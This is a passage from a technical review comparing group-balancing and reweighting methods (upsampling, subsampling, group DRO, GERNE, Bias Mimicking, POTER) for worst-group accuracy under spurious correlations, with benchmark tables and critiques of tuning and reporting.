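| Subsampling by class | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Upsampling by group | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
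| Subsampling by group | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Upsampling by group beat ERM on all four data sets, but only by about two points on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. ERM was a much stronger baseline here than in most papers. It scored 85.5% on Waterbirds, about 25 points more than Sagawa and colleagues got by training a network until it fit every image. On this data set, careful tuning of ERM seems to have mattered far more than balancing.

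The two-point gain from upsampling by group on MultiNLI may be luck. The dataset's three classes are almost equal in size, so subsampling by class discards only 309 of 206,175 sentence pairs and is practically the same as ERM. It still scored 2.7 points lower than ERM, which is a bigger difference than the gain from upsampling.

Upsampling and subsampling by group scored within 1.5 points of each other on every benchmark. Among the methods that used group labels in training, the only statistically significant difference was group DRO's lead on MultiNLI, 8.4 points over the next best method. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that full balancing is too drastic for a shortcut that helps with so few examples. This is plausible because the two rare groups, entailments and neutral pairs, both with a negation word, make up 1.7% of the data, but upsampling by group gives them a third of the draws. Group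 DRO can increase their share by less.

Upsampling that stops early can resemble subsampling. The best upsampled model on Waterbirds trained for only three passes. By then, each waterbird on land had been drawn about 64 times, and about a third of the landbirds on land had never been drawn. The resemblance is weaker on CelebA. Idrissi and colleagues estimate that three passes covered 44% of the majority examples for their best model, but their formula gives 44% after one pass and 83% after three. According to their list of settings, that model trained for about six passes.

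### How large is GERNE's lead?

The claim that upsampling leaves a biased representation is based on a comparison with GERNE. Asaad and colleagues report group-balanced accuracy for the first two data sets below and minority accuracy for bFFHQ. The percentages in the first column are the nominal minority shares of the training data.

| Data set | ERM | Upsampling by group | GERNE | GERNE's lead |
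|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 0.5% | 35.19% | 77.68% | 77.79% | 0.11 |
| Colored MNIST, 1% | 52.09% | 84.36% | 84.47% | 0.11 |
| Colored MNIST, 2% | 65.86% | 88.15% | 88.30% | 0.15 |
| Colored MNIST, 5% | 82.17% | 91.98% | 92.16% | 0.18 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 0.5% | 23.08% | 45.10% | 45.34% | 0.24 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 1% | 28.52% | 50.08% | 50.84% | 0.76 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 2% | 30.06% | 54.85% | 55.51% | 0.66 |
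| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 5% | 39.42% | 62.16% | 62.40% | 0.24 |
| bFFHQ, 0.5% | 56.70% | 72.13% | 85.20% | 13.07 |

At a minority share of 0.5%, the standard deviation over three runs was several times GERNE's lead, at about 0.9 points on Colored MNIST and 0.6 on Corrupted CIFAR-10. GERNE's other leads on Corrupted CIFAR-10, of 0.76 and 0.66 points, are small but may be real, because they are larger than the variation between runs would suggest.

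GERNE's lead in all nine rows is less impressive than it looks, because Asaad and colleagues tuned GERNE over a range of settings that includes upsampling by group. Picking the better of two equally good settings by their scores on the reported runs would give an advantage by chance alone. With three runs and a standard deviation of 0.9 points, that advantage would average about 0.3 points, which is more than GERNE's lead on Colored MNIST.

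The 13-point lead on bFFHQ is far too large for this explanation to account for. However, part of the lead could come from over-representing the minority, because the score leaves out the majority groups.

The bFFHQ scores also changed between versions of the paper. In the earlier version, Asaad and colleagues reported 69.80% for upsampling and 77.10% for GERNE, a lead of 7.3 points. In the later version, upsampling scored 2.3 points higher and GERNE 8.1 points higher, while the upsampling scores on the other data sets stayed the same. GERNE's increase alone was larger than its original lead, so the result apparently depends a good deal on training details.

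One comparison on bFFHQ does count against upsampling. Two methods beat upsampling with the true groups, even though they had no group labels for the training data. GERNE, which had to guess the groups, reached 76.8%, and DeNetDM reached 75.7%. Memorisation is a likely reason, because upsampling draws each of the 96 minority faces about 100 times per pass, though over-representation of the minority could again explain part of the difference.

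Upsampling still beat ERM by 42 points on the hardest version of Colored MNIST, 22 on the hardest version of Corrupted CIFAR-10 and 15 on bFFHQ. These gaps somewhat overstate the effect of balancing, because upsampling used group labels that ERM did not have, and Asaad and colleagues copied the ERM scores from an earlier paper instead of running ERM in their own code. As the minority share rose to 5%, the gap narrowed to 10 points on Colored MNIST but stayed above 20 on Corrupted CIFAR-10.

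### One test bed, three levels of group knowledge

*Change is Hard*, by Yang and colleagues, compares many methods under shared conditions. Asaad and colleagues reprint the leading scores and add GERNE, using the same networks and data augmentation. The table below gives worst-group accuracy for the methods most relevant to this report.

| Group labels known in | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
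|---|---|---|---|---|
| training and validation | ERM | 69.1% | 62.6% | 63.7% |
| | Upsampling | 77.7% | 87.4% | 73.3% |
| | Loss weighting | 86.9% | 89.7% | 65.3% |
| | GERNE | 90.2% | 92.0% | 74.7% |
| validation only | ERM | 69.1% | 57.6% | 63.2% |
| | Upsampling | 70.0% | 82.2% | 68.2% |
| | Loss weighting | 72.5% | 81.5% | 69.9% |
| | GERNE | 90.2% | 86.3% | 71.0% |
| neither | ERM | 69.1% | 57.6% | 63.2% |
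| | Upsampling | 70.0% | 74.1% | 61.0% |
| | GERNE | 89.9% | 74.2% | 63.1% |

When all group labels were known, loss weighting scored 9.2 points higher than upsampling on Waterbirds and 2.3 higher on CelebA, but 8.0 lower on CivilComments. Arguments about gradient noise imply that upsampling should be more stable, but these scores don't support a general rule in either direction.

Without group labels for the training data, neither method can balance the true groups, so both presumably balance the classes. In this setting, the two methods ranked in the opposite order on CelebA and CivilComments, though they were less than two points apart. On CivilComments, loss weighting scored 4.6 points higher without the training group labels than with them, although extra information should not make a well-tuned method worse. Its score with the labels also varied more between runs, with a standard deviation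 of 2.5 points, so large weights on rare comments may have made training unstable.

The top block of the table is optimistic for all methods. When all group labels are known, the test bed's rule is to choose settings by worst-group accuracy on the test set. ERM doesn't use group labels during training, so its scores give an idea of how much this helps. On CelebA it scored 62.6% with settings chosen on the test set and 57.6% with settings chosen on the validation set.

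Without any group labels, upsampling did 2.2 points worse than ERM on CivilComments, while GERNE matched ERM. On CelebA, GERNE beat upsampling by more than four points when the validation set had group labels, but the two methods tied when there were no group labels at all.

GERNE's 12.5-point lead over upsampling on Waterbirds, in the top block, is hard to attribute to the extrapolation. Asaad and colleagues ran their own code with equal shares and no extrapolation on bFFHQ, but not on these three data sets, so a difference in implementation could account for part of the lead.

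### Repeating, discarding and weighting side by side

In 2022, comparisons of methods for debiasing image classifiers often left out the simplest forms of balancing. In *Bias Mimicking*, Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2022) added subsampling and loss weighting to such a comparison and adjusted the number of passes over the data so that every method trained on the same number of batches. The table shows minority accuracy on two CelebA tasks, for which they removed images to strengthen the correlation with gender.

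| Task | ERM | Upsampling | Loss weighting | Subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling or not | 84.3% | 91.5% | 92.4% | 92.1% |
| Black hair or not | 82.7% | 85.6% | 88.0% | 87.3% |

Upsampling was the weakest balancing method on both tasks, but it still beat ERM by 3 to 7 points. The other two methods did well on CelebA but had problems on CIFAR-S, a version of CIFAR-10 in which half the classes appear mostly in colour and the other half mostly in grey. Subsampling leaves only a tenth of the CIFAR-S images. Group-balanced accuracy was 88.2%, half a point below ERM, although minority accuracy rose by 0.9 points.

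Loss weighting did worse. Even after Qraitem and colleagues cut its learning rate from 0.1 to 0.0001, its minority accuracy was more than ten points below the 91% of their own method, and so also below ERM's 82.8%. Weighting therefore lowered accuracy on the images it was supposed to help. They attribute this to the instability that An and colleagues described.

They also examined a popular benchmark and decided not to use it. The task was to detect heavy makeup in CelebA portraits, again with gender as the spurious attribute. When three people compared pairs of images, they disagreed with the official labels about 32% of the time. The test set contained only nine images of men with heavy makeup. Three showed the same person, and the researchers could not confirm the labels of four others by eye. Ranking methods on a group this small would mean very little.

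### Removing the correlation without equal shares

An attribute is uninformative about the class if it occurs in the same proportions in every class, even if some groups are more common than others. Schrouff and colleagues use this condition in joint balancing, and Qraitem and colleagues use it in Bias Mimicking. For each class, Bias Mimicking makes a version of the data set that keeps every image in that class and discards images from the other classes until their mix of attributes matches.

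In Waterbirds, one version of the training set would keep all 3,682 landbirds, 95% of which are on land, and match that proportion by keeping all 56 waterbirds on land and only about 3 of those on water. The other version would keep all 1,113 waterbirds, all 184 landbirds on water and about 10 landbirds on land. Within each version, the background does not predict the label. No version repeats an image, and every image appears in at least one version. Each class has a separate output trained on that class's version, and a final layer is then trained to combine the frozen features.

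Averaged over four benchmarks, Bias Mimicking beat the other sampling methods by more than three points in minority accuracy. Its minority accuracy fell quickly when the mixes were only partly matched. On the two CelebA tasks above, it did no better than loss weighting. These results fit the idea that repeating and discarding images hurts accuracy on harder tasks, but the method's separate outputs also change how the network trains, so the comparison doesn't isolate that effect.

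More recent evidence comes from Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*. Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest cost. Their method, POTER, uses it to give every training image its own weight:

1. Build a reference set from validation images, mostly or entirely from the minority groups.
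2. Within each class, use a pretrained network's features to find the cheapest way of matching the training images to the reference images.
3. For each training image $i$, compute a number $f_i$ that measures how much the total cost would rise if this image counted for more.
4. Give the image a weight proportional to $e^{-f_i/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are.
5. Train the network once, using these weights on the loss.

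Images that resemble the reference set have a low $f_i$ and get a large weight. POTER reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.9% on Waterbirds, 90.4% on CelebA and 71.0% on CivilComments (with 16 groups). Group DRO, which also used group labels for the training data, reached 90.6%, 89.3% and 69.0%.

Jo and colleagues publish the average weight of each group, from which one can work out the effective mix of the training data.

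| Group | Share under upsampling by group | Share under POTER |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 25% | 23% |
| Landbird on water | 25% | 24% |
| Waterbird on land | 25% | 12% |
| Waterbird on water | 25% | 41% |
| Non-blond woman | 25% | 41% |
| Non-blond man | 25% | 14% |
| Blond woman | 25% | 34% |
| Blond man | 25% | 11% |

The weights give the rarest group in each data set less than half the share that upsampling would. In CelebA, they still remove almost all of the correlation between gender and hair colour, since blond people account for 45% of the women's weight and 43% of the men's. Some correlation remains in Waterbirds, where a rule based on the background would be right for 64% of the weighted data, compared with 95% of the original data and 50% after upsampling.

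High worst-group accuracy therefore doesn't require equal shares, and an engineer may be able to put less weight on a few dozen rare images than upsampling does. It's unclear whether the lower weight is why POTER works, because the comparison doesn't include plain upsampling. POTER also relies on some images within a group much more than others. The middle half of the waterbirds on land, for instance, have weights between 0.9 and 16 times the average.

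Those differences help when labels are wrong. Jo and colleagues gave a random 10% of the Waterbirds training images the wrong label. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% to 72.9%, while POTER's fell only from 90.9% to 89.4%. With 30% of the labels wrong, group DRO scored 52.2% and POTER scored 85.3%.

Upsampling by group would probably suffer much as group DRO did, since both depend on the composition of the rare groups. With 10% of the labels flipped, the "waterbirds on land" group would contain about 350 mislabelled landbirds and only about 50 real waterbirds. Upsampling would then fill a quarter of every batch with images from this group, seven out of eight of them mislabelled.

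### More classes, more groups and an easier shortcut

Waterbirds and CelebA each have only two classes and four groups. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue et al., 2023) compared ERM with eight debiasing methods on harder data as well, training over 5,000 models. In SpuCoAnimals, the classes are landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs, and the spurious attribute is the background. In SpuCoSun, the classes are types of scene, and the spurious attribute is an object added by an image generator. In each of SpuCoSun's four classes, 98.5% of the training images contain the usual kind of object, and three minority groups make up 0.5% each.

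The table compares upsampling by group with ERM and group DRO. Average accuracy weights each group by its share of the training data.

| Data set | Groups | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, upsampling | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ERM | Average, upsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4 | 80.1% | 88.1% | 85.7% | 97.8% | 95.5% |
| CelebA | 4 | 78.7% | 88.6% | 89.4% | 83.4% | 91.1% |
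| UrbanCars | 8 | 56.8% | 82.7% | 78.9% | 96.4% | 92.8% |
| SpuCoAnimals | 8 | 39.0% | 69.9% | 67.1% | 75.8% | 79.1% |
| SpuCoSun | 16 | 29.3% | 69.9% | 65.5% | 96.0% | 79.1% |

Upsampling's gain over ERM grew from 8 points on Waterbirds to about 41 on SpuCoSun, where it had the highest worst-group accuracy of any method. (Its scores on SpuCoAnimals and SpuCoSun are identical, which may be a copying error.) Upsampling also beat the more elaborate group DRO on nearly every data set. Group DRO is slightly ahead on CelebA in Joshi and colleagues' table, although they write that upsampling beat it on all data sets. They suspect that constantly changing the group weights makes group DRO harder to optimise when there are many groups.

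Progressive data expansion was the best method on CelebA, UrbanCars and SpuCoAnimals. It starts training on a small group-balanced subset and gradually adds the remaining data. It beat upsampling by 2.4 points on CelebA, 1.6 on UrbanCars and 0.2 on SpuCoAnimals.

On SpuCoSun, balancing also lowered average accuracy by 17 points compared with ERM. Majority images make up 98.5% of this average, so nearly all of the drop comes from them. Some loss is unavoidable because the added object helps to classify these images. But for an engineer who expects new data to resemble the training data, upsampling would be clearly worse than ERM here.

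A second version of SpuCoSun offers the most direct evidence that balanced batches still favour an easy shortcut. The images are the same apart from the added object. In the standard version, the usual object in a recreational scene is a basketball, a golf ball or a tennis ball. In the "fast" version it is always a golf ball, and the other classes also have a single usual object, so networks learn the shortcut sooner. Upsampling by group reached 69.9% accuracy in the worst group on the standard version (standard deviation 0.6 points) but only 64.4% on the fast one (1.5 points).

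If equal shares made the ease of the shortcut irrelevant, the two scores should be about the same. We would expect the difference if the network first memorises the repeated minority images and then returns to the shortcut, because an easier shortcut would then gain weight faster. However, Joshi and colleagues did not test for memorisation, and they tuned the settings separately for each version. Group DRO lost only 0.8 points between the two versions, and last-layer retraining gained 0.9. The effect comes from one pair of data sets and needs to be replicated before it can count as strong evidence.

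### How tuning changes the ranking

Idrissi and colleagues repeated their selection of models under two less favourable conditions. In one, they chose models by average validation accuracy, as an engineer without group labels would. In the other, they considered only models with a weak L2 penalty and no early stopping. Subtracting the losses they report from the original scores gives these worst-group accuracies, averaged over the four data sets:

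| Method | Full tuning | Chosen by average accuracy | Weak regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5% | 57.9% | 64.1% |
| Upsampling by class | 76.2% | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| Upsampling by group | 78.4% | 61.2% | 66.4% |
| Subsampling by group | 78.8% | 68.4% | 77.3% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% | 70.2% |

Under full tuning, upsampling and subsampling by group are nearly tied. Under weak regularisation, upsampling by group is 11 points behind subsampling, though still slightly ahead of ERM. It also does worse than upsampling by class in both of the less favourable conditions, even though it uses more information. This harm relative to class balancing fits the arguments about memorisation, since balancing by group repeats the rarest images far more often than balancing by class does.

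The settings that Idrissi and colleagues selected show that upsampling avoids the problem through short training and strong regularisation. Their best upsampled model on Waterbirds trained for three passes with an L2 penalty of 1, the strongest they tried, while their best subsampled model trained for 175 passes with a penalty of 0.01. Subsampling is also faster, with a median of 5 minutes per pass compared with 33 for upsampling, so an engineer can try more settings in the same time.

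Good settings were easier to find when training used group labels. On CivilComments, the five best settings for upsampling by group scored between 71.4% and 72.0%, while the five best for upsampling by class scored between 52.6% and 68.3%. A slightly less thorough search could therefore have made upsampling by class look much worse than ERM.

Poor settings can lower worst-group accuracy far more than the choice of method does. Joshi and colleagues found that the worst settings within the recommended ranges gave at most 30% of the worst-group accuracy of the best settings. A method that can reach 88% would therefore get about 26% or less with the worst settings. On UrbanCars, their search for better settings raised the scores of existing methods by an average of 23% over the published results.

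Methods that guess the groups take the most compute to tune, because every change to the guessing stage requires training another complete model. Joshi and colleagues propose checking the guesses directly on validation images with known groups, which they estimate takes about a hundredth of the compute. Better guesses generally went with higher worst-group accuracy in the final model.

Published scores for the same method on the same data can therefore differ widely. The table compares worst-group accuracy for ERM and group upsampling in four studies.

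| Study | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, upsampling | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, upsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izmailov and colleagues, no early stopping | 68.9% | 67.7% | 44.0% | 49.1% |
| Yang and colleagues | 69.1% | 77.7% | 62.6% | 87.4% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | 87.6% | 79.7% | 84.3% |
| Joshi and colleagues | 80.1% | 88.1% | 78.7% | 88.6% |

On Waterbirds, upsampling ranges from 1.2 points worse than ERM to 8.6 points better, and its score varies by 20 points. On CelebA it always helps, by 5 to 25 points. A new method can therefore show a large lead over upsampling if it is compared with one of the lower scores. For example, GERNE's 90.2% on Waterbirds is 12.5 points above the upsampling score from Yang and colleagues but only 2.1 points above the one from Joshi and colleagues.
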